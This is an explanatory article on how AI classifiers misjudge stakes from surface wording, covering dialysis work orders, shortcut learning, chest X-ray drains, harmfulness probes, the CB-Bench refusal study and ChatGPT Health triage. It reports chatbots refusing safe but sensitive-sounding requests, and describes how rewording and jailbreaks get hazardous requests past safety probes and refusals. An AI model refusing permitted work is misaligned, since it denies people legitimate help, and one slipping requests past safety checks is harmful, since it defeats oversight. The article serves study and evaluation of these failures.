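# Surface-similarity mistakes when AI systems categorize safety-critical work

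## What is a surface-similarity mistake about stakes?

A surface-similarity mistake about stakes occurs when an automated system misjudges how serious something is because of what it resembles. The system may label a dangerous case routine because it is worded like a routine one, or block or prioritize a harmless case because it is full of alarming words. Organizations now use AI to sort patients' messages, social media posts, research requests, contracts, incident reports and maintenance jobs, often by how much is at stake, and the mistake can occur in any of these uses.

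Two invented maintenance requests both read "replace the carbon filter". One is for an office water cooler, and the other is for the water supply of a hospital's dialysis unit, where machines clean the blood of patients whose kidneys have failed. If nobody replaces the water cooler's filter for a month, the water may taste of chlorine.

The dialysis filter matters more because utilities disinfect tap water with chlorine or with monochloramine, a compound of chlorine and ammonia. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains in *Common Health Questions Related to Monochloramine* (2009) that dialysis patients can safely drink this water, but that clinics must remove both chemicals before the water enters a dialysis machine, where it comes into direct contact with blood. There the chemicals can destroy red blood cells. The Virginia Department of Health describes the result as a type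 of anemia in which the blood cannot carry enough oxygen. Carbon filters are the main way to remove the chemicals, according to *Revisions to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix H* (2026), inspection guidance from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reported in *Chloramine Contamination of Hemodialysis Water Supplies* (1988) that 44 patients at a large urban dialysis facility needed blood transfusions after chloramine got through a spent carbon filter. The facility had roughly tripled the capacity of its water system without adding carbon filtration, and the filter wore out early because of the faster water flow, not because a work order was late. A late replacement doesn't always harm anyone, because CMS requires two carbon beds in series and lets a clinic run for up to 72 hours with the first bed spent, provided that water leaving the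 second still tests clean. So the dialysis order has to be done within hours or days, and a system is wrong to group it with a water cooler order that can wait until someone is free.

### Classifiers, stakes and surface cues

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "critical" and "routine". It can be a small model trained for a single job or a large language model (LLM), the kind of general text-producing system behind chatbots. LLM classifiers usually run inside a pipeline, a chain of ordinary software that includes the model. *Ticket routing*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a typical pipeline for customer-support tickets. A program puts the ticket's text into a prompt with the permitted categories and a few worked examples. The model writes its reasoning and then a label. The program extracts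 the label and sends the ticket to whoever handles that category. The next step may depend on the label alone, so an order can go to the wrong queue even if the model's reasoning mentions the dialysis unit.

Zhou and Patel (2026), in *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance*, used data from 11 chillers, the large machines that cool buildings. They used an LLM and an industry standard to draw up 137 codes for failures and maintenance tasks, then labelled old work orders with them. Such codes record the type of job, such as a compressor overhaul. The orders for both carbon filters could correctly receive the same code. They differ in the equipment involved and who depends on it, and a system that sorts well by type of job may have learned nothing about either.

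"Stakes" means how much harm follows if a system puts an item in the wrong category. A surface cue is a word, phrase, format or visual feature that often accompanies a category but does not determine the consequences. Capital letters and the word "leak" are both surface cues. Most work orders that mention a gas leak are probably serious, so a classifier that relies on the word will usually be right, but it will make mistakes on orders that look more or less serious than they are.

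Crossing the two gives a grid:

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Mild appearance** | "Replace the carbon filter, office water cooler" | "Replace the carbon filter, dialysis unit" |
| **Alarming appearance** | "EMERGENCY!! Coffee machine dead, third floor" | "Gas smell in boiler room, two staff dizzy" |

A classifier that responds only to tone gets the water cooler and the gas leak right, though for a poor reason, and gets the other two wrong. It gives the high-stakes dialysis order a low-stakes label, which is a false negative, or missed critical case. The coffee machine becomes a false positive, or false alarm. These two mismatched cells are the subject here. In *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) built a test of chatbots on such a grid. One example of alarming words without danger is "How to kill a Python process?", a question about stopping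 a computer program.

The false alarm over the coffee machine only makes somebody walk upstairs, but other false alarms do more harm. A post that names a poison to warn people about it contains the same words as a post that recommends it. If a filter removes both, people no longer see the warning.

### Other reasons for a wrong label

If a system calls the dialysis order routine, surface similarity is only one possible explanation, and the other explanations call for different repairs.

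An error counts as a surface-similarity mistake only if the system had access to the decisive fact and gave it too little weight. Sometimes the record may simply lack that fact. For example, it might read "replace the carbon filter, unit 4", when nothing the system can consult explains what unit 4 is. Even an expert could do no better with that record. Zhou and Patel note that the descriptions in manually created work orders often contain jargon and may be incomplete. The fix for this kind of error is a better form or a link to the equipment register.

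Sometimes the problem is how the categories are defined. "Critical" might mean that people are in danger or that production stops. If the instructions define it as production stopping, a system that labels the dialysis order "routine" has done what its operator asked. Anthropic tells users in its guide that Claude's ability to route tickets is "directly proportional" to how well they define their categories.

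Experts can also disagree when they have all the facts. Suppose the first carbon bed is spent and the second still tests clean. One engineer might call the replacement critical because only one barrier now protects the patients, while another might call it urgent but not critical because the guidance allows three days. A test that counts only one of these answers as correct will record a difference of judgment as an error.

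A deliberately cautious policy can produce many false alarms without anyone making a surface-similarity mistake. A hospital might send every order from a clinical building to a human reviewer, knowing that most of them concern light bulbs. The policy may be wasteful, but the hospital has accepted the false alarms in order to miss fewer critical orders. Google's teaching material on machine learning similarly says that it may make sense to set a classifier to flag more when false alarms do little harm and misses do a great deal.

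Deception is the hardest of these to separate from a surface-similarity mistake, because a deceiver may exploit the same weakness. Someone who wants to get a hazardous request past a classifier can word it mildly, and the classifier then makes the same mistake as with the dialysis order. An honest technician writes "replace the carbon filter" because that is the job, while an adversary tries different phrasings until one works. The failure rate under attack therefore depends partly on how long the attacker keeps trying, and a failure rate measured on honest traffic does not predict it. A sender can also lie about the facts, by writing "water cooler" for a dialysis machine. In that case the classifier has false information and would have misjudged the request even if it had considered the consequences.

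Paired tests, which compare two inputs that differ in one controlled respect, help to sort these cases. One test changes the wording but keeps the consequences the same. For example, a tester could rewrite the water-cooler order as "Carbon filter in office cooler DEAD!! Replace!!". If the label moves from routine to critical, the change in wording caused it. The other test keeps the wording the same but changes the consequences, as in the example of the two filters. The label should then change, and if it doesn't, the system has missed the difference in consequences.

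The question has limits, partly because it is hard to change only the wording of an order. If a dialysis technician adds "urgent", the word is also evidence, because the technician may have seen a test result that the order does not mention. A sensible human dispatcher would take the word into account. Where the record omits the location, tone may be the only evidence available. Neither comparison can establish which label was right. That requires several informed people to label the order independently, and if they disagree, the problem arose before the classifier saw the order.

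### Experts, novices and physics problems

The contrast between what a problem looks like and what governs it comes from well-known research on human learners. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight advanced physics PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 cards, each with a textbook mechanics problem, by how they would solve the problems. The participants could not use pencil or paper.

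The experts (PhD students) and novices (undergraduates) made about the same number of piles, 8.4 and 8.6 on average, and both groups came close to reproducing their piles on a second attempt. But all eight novices put together two problems about rotating disks, and seven of the eight paired two problems about blocks on inclined planes, while the experts grouped problems that looked nothing alike but could be solved with the same law, such as the conservation of energy. The experts were also slower on the first sort, taking 45 seconds a problem compared with 30 for the novices.

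In a second experiment, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 new problems that roughly crossed objects with laws, much as the grid above crosses appearance with stakes. Two of the problems were identical except for the question at the end. The researchers published only four people's sorts, so this part is closer to a set of case studies. One novice sorted almost entirely by object. He also labelled two problems "conservation of energy" because the text talked about energy, but the researchers had included these as traps, and the main principle in both was conservation of momentum. A physics professor differed from the researchers' own answers on one of the 20 problems.

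Experts do pay attention to wording. In a separate exercise, eight experts and eight novices circled the words that helped them judge how hard each problem was. The two groups largely circled the same words, but the experts inferred more from them. Physicists who thought aloud spoke of a "before and after situation", which they had to infer because no problem states it outright. Chi and colleagues concluded that the cues experts use are "not the words themselves, but what they signify".

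The same distinction applies to the filters. To an engineer, "dialysis" means the water will touch blood. A classifier could learn to treat it as just another alarming word. It would then flag the carbon filter correctly but also flag a request to repaint the dialysis unit's waiting room, so one correct label isn't enough to tell whether the classifier understood the stakes or only reacted to the word.

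The original study was small, and later work suggests that introductory students rely less on surface features than it found. Mason and Singh (2016), in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, gave a similar task to 403 students. One class of 109 sorted a set that included seven of the 1981 problems, the only ones Mason and Singh could recover. On those seven, 19% of the class used "inclined planes" as a category, compared with half of the original eight undergraduates. In the same class, 18% sorted by Newton's second law and 31% by energy principles, categories that none of the original eight had used. One possible reason is that the 1981 volunteers were no longer taking the course and had forgotten some of it. Mason and Singh argue that it is wrong to call all introductory students novices.

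In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre asked people whether pairs of problems would be solved in similar ways. Surface resemblance clearly worsened even experts' judgments, though they relied mostly on the underlying principle. Reliance on surface cues is therefore better seen as a matter of degree than as a sign of ignorance.

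At least one language model has taken a version of the card-sorting test. Kortemeyer (2025), in *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking to sort 60 questions from his old final exams by similarity of solution. The model produced groups such as "momentum and collisions" and "circuits", which Kortemeyer judged to be relevant to the solutions and "not novice-like". So a language model can sort by something deeper than the objects a problem mentions, at least when the prompt asks for it. However, this was a single batch, and the exam questions were not written to set appearance against principle, as the problems in the 1981 researchers' second experiment were. Physics problems also have no stakes in the sense used here, because sorting one wrongly hurts nobody.

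### Counting the mistakes

Many classifiers give each item a score, then flag the items that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the critical items but raises more false alarms. Google defines the standard measures, which apply to work orders as follows.

- **Accuracy** is the share of all orders that the system labels correctly.
- **Recall** is the share of truly critical orders that it catches: critical orders flagged, divided by all critical orders.
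- **False positive rate** is the share of routine orders that it wrongly flags: routine orders flagged, divided by all routine orders.

All three measures depend on the threshold, but a fourth, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not. It is the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen critical order a higher score than a randomly chosen routine one. Suppose three critical orders score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and two routine ones score 0.7 and 0.1. The critical order scores higher in four of the six possible critical-routine pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. An AUROC of 1 means every critical order scores above every routine one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, routine orders tend to score above critical ones.

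Accuracy is the most familiar of these figures and the most misleading when critical items are rare. For example, a set of 10,000 work orders might include 100 critical ones. System A labels every order routine. System B catches 95 of the critical orders and raises 900 false alarms. In this example, each false alarm does one unit of harm and each missed critical order does 500.

| | System A | System B |
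|---|---|---|
| Critical orders missed | 100 | 5 |
| False alarms | 0 | 900 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 90.95% |
| Recall | 0% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 9.1% |
| Total cost | 100 × 500 = 50,000 | 5 × 500 + 900 = 3,400 |

System A is useless, yet it has the higher accuracy. A third system that flagged all 10,000 orders would be right only 1% of the time, but its 9,900 false alarms would do about a fifth as much harm as System A. The figure of 500 is an assumption, and a real hospital would struggle to defend any exact number, but System B does less harm than System A as long as a miss is more than about nine and a half times as bad as a false alarm.

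This matters when someone decides whether a system is good enough to use. Anthropic's guide gives 95% accuracy over 100 test cases as an example of a clear target. On these work orders, System A would meet that target and System B would not, though the target may be sensible for the guide's own categories, such as order tracking and refunds. A random sample of 100 orders would also contain only one critical order on average, and Google warns that recall means little with only one or two positive cases.

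Better measures, such as recall and AUROC, can still be high when a system makes this mistake. Suppose 90 of the 100 critical orders sound alarming and ten sound mild, and all five of System B's misses are among the mild ones. Its overall recall is 95%, but its recall is 100% on the alarming-sounding orders and only 50% on the mild-sounding ones, which resemble the dialysis filter order. Similarly, a classifier that scores orders by tone alone may have a fairly high AUROC on the full 10,000, since tone and stakes usually match. If it were tested only on mild-sounding critical orders and alarming-sounding routine ones, it would rank the routine order above the critical one in nearly every pair, and its AUROC would fall towards zero.

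## Why do classifiers follow wording and appearance instead of consequences?

Most classifiers learn from labelled examples, with no instructions about which features to use. Training adjusts the model to bring its outputs closer to the labels, so any feature that helps predict the labels gains influence, whether or not it has anything to do with harm. If alarming words appear in nearly all the dangerous examples and very few of the safe ones, a classifier can get a nearly perfect score from those words alone.

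### How training rewards a cue

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 work orders, half critical and half routine. The tone matches the stakes in 980 of them. The other 20 are ten critical orders that sound mild, like the one for the dialysis filter, and ten routine orders that sound alarming, like the one for the coffee machine.

For each order, the model outputs a probability that the order is critical. A formula called the loss measures how far off that probability is. The usual loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct label. An untrained model that gives every order a 50% chance of being critical has a loss of −ln 0.5, or 0.693, on each one.

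Training lowers the average loss in small steps. At each step, software calculates how a slight change to each weight would affect the loss and adjusts the weights accordingly. In logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, each order's pull on the weight for tone equals the model's error, the gap between its predicted probability and the right answer. At the start, that gap is 0.5 for every order. The 980 ordinary orders pull towards relying on tone and the 20 exceptions pull away, so the net pull is 490 − 10 = 480 in favour of tone.

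The pull weakens as the predictions improve. It stops when the model gives alarming orders a 98% chance of being critical and mild ones a 2% chance. Each ordinary order is then wrong by 0.02 and each exception by 0.98, and the two sides balance because 980 × 0.02 and 20 × 0.98 both equal 19.6. At that point the losses are:

| Orders | Number | Loss per order | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone matches stakes | 980 | 0.020 | 19.8 |
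| Tone and stakes differ | 20 | 3.912 | 78.2 |
| All orders | 1,000 | 0.098 (average) | 98.0 |

Using tone alone has cut the average loss from 0.693 to 0.098, a fall of 86%. Classifying the ten mild-sounding critical orders correctly as well would lower it by at most another 0.039. The loss also gives the dialysis filter and coffee machine errors the same weight, although only the filter error can injure patients. The stakes affect the loss only if a developer gives some errors extra weight.

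The exceptions still have some effect, since they account for 80% of the remaining loss. If each work order included a number for the harm a delay would cause, further training would gradually shift the model's reliance to that number, but real work orders have no such field. The model has to infer the harm from combinations such as "carbon filter" and "dialysis", and if the ten mild-sounding critical orders all involve different equipment, it has only one example of each combination to learn from. A large network can also reduce its loss by memorizing the 20 exceptions individually, which won't help it classify orders for unfamiliar machines.

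### Shortcut learning

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected failures of this kind from many uses of AI and argued that they share an underlying problem, which they called shortcut learning. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. In one of their examples, a network recognized cows in pastures but failed on cows in other places because it had relied on the grass. In another, a network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals.

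The idea is older than modern neural networks. Geirhos and colleagues connect it to the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. They also describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling colours apart but were smelling the paint.

To show how a shortcut arises, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than random guessing when the researchers broke the link between shape and position. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels would all have fitted the training pictures, and nothing in those pictures indicated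 that people wanted the shape rule. The work orders above do include 20 exceptions that favour one rule over another.

Ordinary testing doesn't reveal the problem. Developers usually split one collection of examples at random into a training set and a test set, so both contain the same coincidences and a shortcut learned in training also works on the test. Collecting more examples often doesn't help either. Cows spend most of their time on grass, for example, so new photos of cows will mostly show grass too. Geirhos and colleagues also blame the training goal. A network that only has to tell categories apart can use any feature that separates them and ignore everything else that defines an object. For example, standard networks labelled a cat with the skin texture of an elephant as an elephant.

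### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

Research on chest X-rays shows how a shortcut can hide the cases with the highest stakes. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. It can be life-threatening if untreated but is usually benign once treated. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray. The drain is therefore a sign that the patient has had a collapsed lung and that the worst danger has passed.

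*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) it had missed had not been treated with a drain. He then recorded which test images showed a drain. The network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The overall figure mostly reflected performance on treated patients, because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains.

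Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, where one label covers several unlabelled groups of patients and the average hides poor results in one of them. It doesn't always come from a shortcut. They found that another network caught 98.1% of hip fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which are harder to see. Difficulty might also explain the lung result, because doctors may leave a small pneumothorax undrained, and small ones are harder to spot.

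Later studies make it less likely that that explanation is complete. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) used another X-ray collection, CheXpert, in which drains were more common in one sex than the other, and found a significant gap between men and women in how well a classifier detected pneumothorax. The gap was no longer significant when the data were balanced so that drains were equally common in both sexes, and the paper concluded that the drain shortcut had caused much of it. Balancing the drains may also have evened out the number of hard cases in each group, so this result isn't conclusive on its own. But *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* excluded images with drains and still reported systems with AUROCs above 0.94. Those images came from different patients, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a classifier can evidently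 learn to detect pneumothorax without a drain in the image.

The labels may have encouraged the shortcut. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that the labels in the public collection came from radiologists' reports rather than a fresh check of each image, and that some images taken after treatment are still labeled positive. If a lung has re-expanded but the image is still labeled pneumothorax, the drain may be the only thing in it that predicts the label.

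Other groups have found the same pattern with different models. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* reports that CheXNet, an X-ray classifier, did poorly on collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) without chest tubes and improved as the share of cases with tubes rose. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six models trained on X-rays paired with text. Five were better at detecting collapsed lungs when the patients had chest tubes, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a score suited to rare conditions. The exception, CXR-CLIP, probably had little ability to detect collapsed lungs in the first place, since its AUROC for the condition on another set of images was 0.45, where chance is 0.5.

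The size of the gap varies. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, trained a new final layer on top of MedCLIP, one of those six models, and found an AUROC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. They also inspected five X-rays by eye and found that three showed a drain the labels had missed. By their count, 1,692 of the 2,665 pneumothorax images in the test set had drains, which is 63% rather than 80%. Different test images or different annotators could explain the discrepancy. The original figures of 0.94 and 0.77 are therefore better read as one large example of the effect than as typical.

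### Probes that respond to words

Text classifiers can fail in the same way. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. These are the numbers the model computes while processing a text. Developers use probes to detect harmful requests because probes take little compute to run. They hope the activations reflect what a request means, so that a probe can respond to that rather than to the request's vocabulary.

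In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested that hope on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They mixed a collection of harmful requests with a collection of harmless ones, trained a probe on part of the mixture and tested it on the rest. The probes were right more than 98% of the time. They then tried naive Bayes, a statistical method that only counts words and short word sequences. Its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%.

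This comparison shows that counting words is enough to pass the test, though it doesn't prove that the probes were doing so. A high score therefore doesn't show whether a probe responds to harm or to vocabulary. The pictures of stars and moons had the same limitation.

The probes did far worse on harmful requests from collections they had not seen in training. Probes that Wang and colleagues trained on the ForbiddenQuestions collection caught only 0.4% to 15.2% of the requests in another collection, AdvBench. Probes trained on a different collection caught 12% to 43%. One possible reason is that ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while AdvBench and the harmless training examples are mostly instructions, so a probe could have learned to separate questions from instructions.

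In another experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of requests with harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. After GPT-4o reworded the requests, the probes wrongly flagged 0% to 17%. The meaning had stayed roughly the same, so the change in phrasing must have caused most of the drop. The substitutions sometimes produced odd English, such as "a bread", which real users would rarely write, so the false alarm rate on ordinary requests could be quite different.

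*The Illusion of Intent*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, reports an even more striking drop. When the words that best predicted the label were removed, the AUROC of the paper's probes fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. A score that far below 0.5 means that the ranking had reversed. In more than nine out of ten pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, the probe scored the harmless request higher. The remaining words must still have differed between the two groups, but in a way that misled the probe.

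The deleted words may have been real evidence of harm, so it is less clear that the collapse shows a failure to understand harm. If someone deletes "bomb" from "How to make a bomb", a careful human reader couldn't identify the request as harmful either. The experiment shows that the probes depended on particular words. Testing whether they used anything else requires harmful and harmless requests that share a vocabulary. *The Illusion of Intent* includes such a test, and standard probes showed further weaknesses on it.

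*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) reports a larger test with 450 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair cover the same topic in similar phrasing, but one asks for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work, such as analysing malware during an authorized investigation instead of deploying it. Schwarz trained probes for five models on ordinary harmful and harmless requests. On a main set of 70 pairs, the probes' AUROC fell from at least 0.996 to between 0.701 and 0.860. Classifiers based on word and letter sequences fell further, from at least 0.976 to between 0.535 and 0.567, which is close to guessing. The probes therefore detected more than vocabulary, but not enough to be useful as a filter. At thresholds Schwarz had set in advance, they caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

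The same probes blocked at most 1.2% of XSTest, a collection of harmless requests with alarming words, such as the question about killing a Python process. Wang and colleagues report false alarm rates of 40% to 80% for their probes on the same collection. The two studies used different training data and different ways of combining activations, and either could account for the gap. How a probe combines evidence can matter. According to *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), probes that monitor a text as it streams in can become too sensitive to individual technical terms, and requiring evidence from several parts of the text reduces false alarms.

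Training data made a large difference in Schwarz's experiments. When he trained new probes on some of the matched pairs and tested them on others, the AUROC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995 for the three models he tried. In those pairs the topic no longer predicts the label, so a probe has to use some other difference. But a simple word-based classifier trained on the matched pairs also reached 0.955, evidently because the harmful and harmless versions, which language models had generated, still used somewhat different words. A high score on matched pairs is therefore stronger evidence than a high score on an ordinary test, but it doesn't prove that a probe responds to consequences.

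### Two kinds of error in chatbots

A chatbot also classifies requests when it chooses whether to answer or refuse. Wu and colleagues built CB-Bench to test how chatbots make that choice. It contains 600 requests in 150 groups, on subjects such as gene editing, lockpicking and anonymous payments. Each request has a background sentence that sounds either sensitive or innocent, and a question that is either dangerous or safe to answer. Wu and colleagues call these two properties semantic risk and outcome risk. Each group contains all four combinations.

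They tested 12 models and counted two kinds of error on requests that sound safer or more dangerous than they are. One is answering a dangerous request that sounds innocent, which corresponds to missing a critical case. The other is refusing a safe request that sounds sensitive, which is a false alarm. The CB-Score combines the two errors with ratings of the responses, and lower is better. The reasoning models in the table write out intermediate steps before they answer, while the instruct models usually answer directly.

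| Model | Answered dangerous requests that sound innocent | Refused safe requests that sound sensitive | CB-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Instruct models** | | | |
| Llama-3-8B | 18% | 65% | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 43% | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17% | 49% | 0.25 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 69% | 18% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57% | 27% | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 20% | 38% | 0.23 |
| **Reasoning models** | | | |
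| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 84% | 9% | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 78% | 5% | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 68% | 9% | 0.31 |
| QwQ-32B | 65% | 9% | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 18% | 57% | 0.32 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17% | 46% | 0.26 |

None of the twelve models handled both dangerous and safe requests well. Six answered at most 22% of the dangerous requests but refused at least 38% of the safe ones. The other six refused at most 27% of the safe requests but answered at least 57% of the dangerous ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have "consequence-blindness", meaning that they rely on how a request sounds and neglect the consequences of answering it.

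The models gave some weight to consequences, though too little to avoid frequent errors, so "blindness" is too strong a word. A model that judged requests only by their tone would refuse safe but sensitive-sounding requests more often than dangerous but innocent-sounding ones. All 12 models refused the dangerous ones more often. Llama-3-8B, for example, refused 82% of the dangerous requests and 65% of the safe ones. Some of the trade-off between refusing safe requests and accepting dangerous ones probably also reflects how cautious each developer made its model, as if they had set different thresholds on the same imperfect score.

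Wu and colleagues also report that reasoning makes the problem worse, mainly because reasoning models refuse more harmless requests, but their results don't show that reasoning itself has a consistent effect. The results support the claim for one pair of models, in which Qwen3-30B-Thinking refused 57% of the safe requests and the instruct version refused 38%. But four of the six reasoning models refused 9% or less, fewer than any instruct model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B has a worse CB-Score than Llama-3.1-8B, which is built on the same base model, but this is because it answered more of the dangerous requests (84% compared with 22%), not because it refused more harmless ones. DeepSeek made its distilled models by training existing ones on the output of a larger reasoning model, so they differ from the instruct versions in more than their use of reasoning.

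All 12 are open models from 2024 and 2025 with at most 32 billion parameters, so their error rates are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. GPT-4o wrote the requests, which people then filtered, and GPT-4o also judged the answers. Wu and colleagues compared its judgments with those of three human annotators on 100 answers and found high agreement, but any danger GPT-4o fails to recognize could have affected both the requests and the scores.

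### Models can represent harm without acting on it

A model could make these errors because it doesn't represent how dangerous a request is. It could also represent the danger correctly and still choose the wrong response. In the second case, a better method might extract the information already in the model.

Some of the evidence for the second explanation is weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues asked three of their models directly whether requests were harmful, and the models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time. The researchers concluded that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use this understanding. But the requests came from the same standard collections on which word counting works well, so the high scores show that the models recognize typical harmful requests, not that they can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones that use alarming language.

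In a more demanding test, Wu and colleagues trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using only requests in which tone and danger agree, then tested them on requests in which they disagree. A probe that had learned tone should get these wrong. Probes on the model's early processing layers did poorly, but those on the middle layers separated dangerous requests from safe ones almost perfectly. Accuracy dropped again in the later layers. The model's own answers were much worse than the middle-layer probes, as it answered 61% of the dangerous requests that sounded innocent and refused 26% of the safe ones that sounded sensitive.

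This result is hard to reconcile with the findings of Wang and colleagues, whose probes failed on new collections whether they read the first, middle or last layer. But the requests in CB-Bench all have the same two-sentence form, while the collections Wang and colleagues used differ in grammar and style as well as content. Middle layers may contain a usable signal about danger that a probe can no longer detect when the format changes. The CB-Bench questions might also contain verbal hints, although Wu and colleagues tried to keep the wording neutral.

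In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for representations of harmfulness and refusal inside the same model. They collected harmful and harmless requests, including some of each that the model refused and some that it accepted. They compared the model's activations at two points in the input: the last word or word fragment of the user's request, and the end of the full prompt, after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn. At the first point, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, and at the second, by whether the model would refuse. A harmless request that the model refused therefore resembled other harmless requests at the first point and other refused requests at the second.

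Activations can differ between groups without affecting what a model does, so Zhao and colleagues also tested the effect of changing them. They calculated the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests, called the harmfulness direction, and used a similar method to calculate a refusal direction. Adding either direction to the activations for a harmless request could make the model refuse it. To distinguish the two effects, they appended a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer for harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it as "No".

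The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model assesses a request and doesn't just trigger a refusal. The unchanged "No" is harder to interpret because "No" is also a typical word of refusal, so the refusal direction may have made that word more likely whatever the model's assessment was. The harmfulness direction could also contain surface cues, because it comes from comparing harmful and harmless examples, just as a probe does. The strongest evidence against a purely verbal explanation is that the wrongly refused requests grouped with the harmless ones.

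The separation helps explain some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that certain jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely intact. Their detector, Latent Guard, classifies requests using only the harmfulness signal. With the model Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of a set of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to label requests as safe or unsafe. A later paper, *HARC* (2026), describes a training method that links the harmfulness and refusal directions so that a model is more likely to refuse requests it represents as harmful.

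## Do chatbots miss emergencies that look mild?

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Under-triage means treating a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means treating it as more urgent. Many people now describe their symptoms to a chatbot at home and ask whether to see a doctor, which is a kind of triage. A chatbot that judges urgency by how severe the symptoms seem could reassure someone whose emergency still looks mild. Most tests of chatbot triage use vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented patients. Clinicians decide in advance how urgent each case is.

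### Two emergencies that ChatGPT Health often missed

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Researchers led from the Mount Sinai hospital system in New York tested it on January 9–11 and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only the patient's symptoms and history and one that also had data such as laboratory results and vital signs. They then made 16 variants of each version, for a total of 960 questions, by changing the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether someone had downplayed the symptoms.

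ChatGPT Health had to answer each question with one letter: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24–48 hours, or D for going to the emergency department now. It also had to explain its choice and state its confidence. Three physicians had chosen the correct letters using clinical guidelines. They accepted either of two neighbouring letters for half of the vignettes, the edge cases, and only one letter for the rest, the clear cases.

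News coverage focused on the emergencies. Healthcare Brew (2026), for example, reported that ChatGPT Health failed to send users to the emergency room in 52% of the cases that needed it. That figure comes from 33 of 64 answers, all about two scenarios. One patient has an asthma attack, and the other has diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a complication of diabetes in which acids build up in the blood. ChatGPT Health chose C in all 33 wrong answers, 28 of which were about the asthma patient.

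The 64 answers are closer to four test cases than to 64 independent ones, because the 16 variants of a vignette describe the same illness. A journal reviewer raised this point with Ramaswamy and colleagues before publication. The reviewer also commented on the small number of emergencies, which led them to test four more: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health chose D in all 128 answers.

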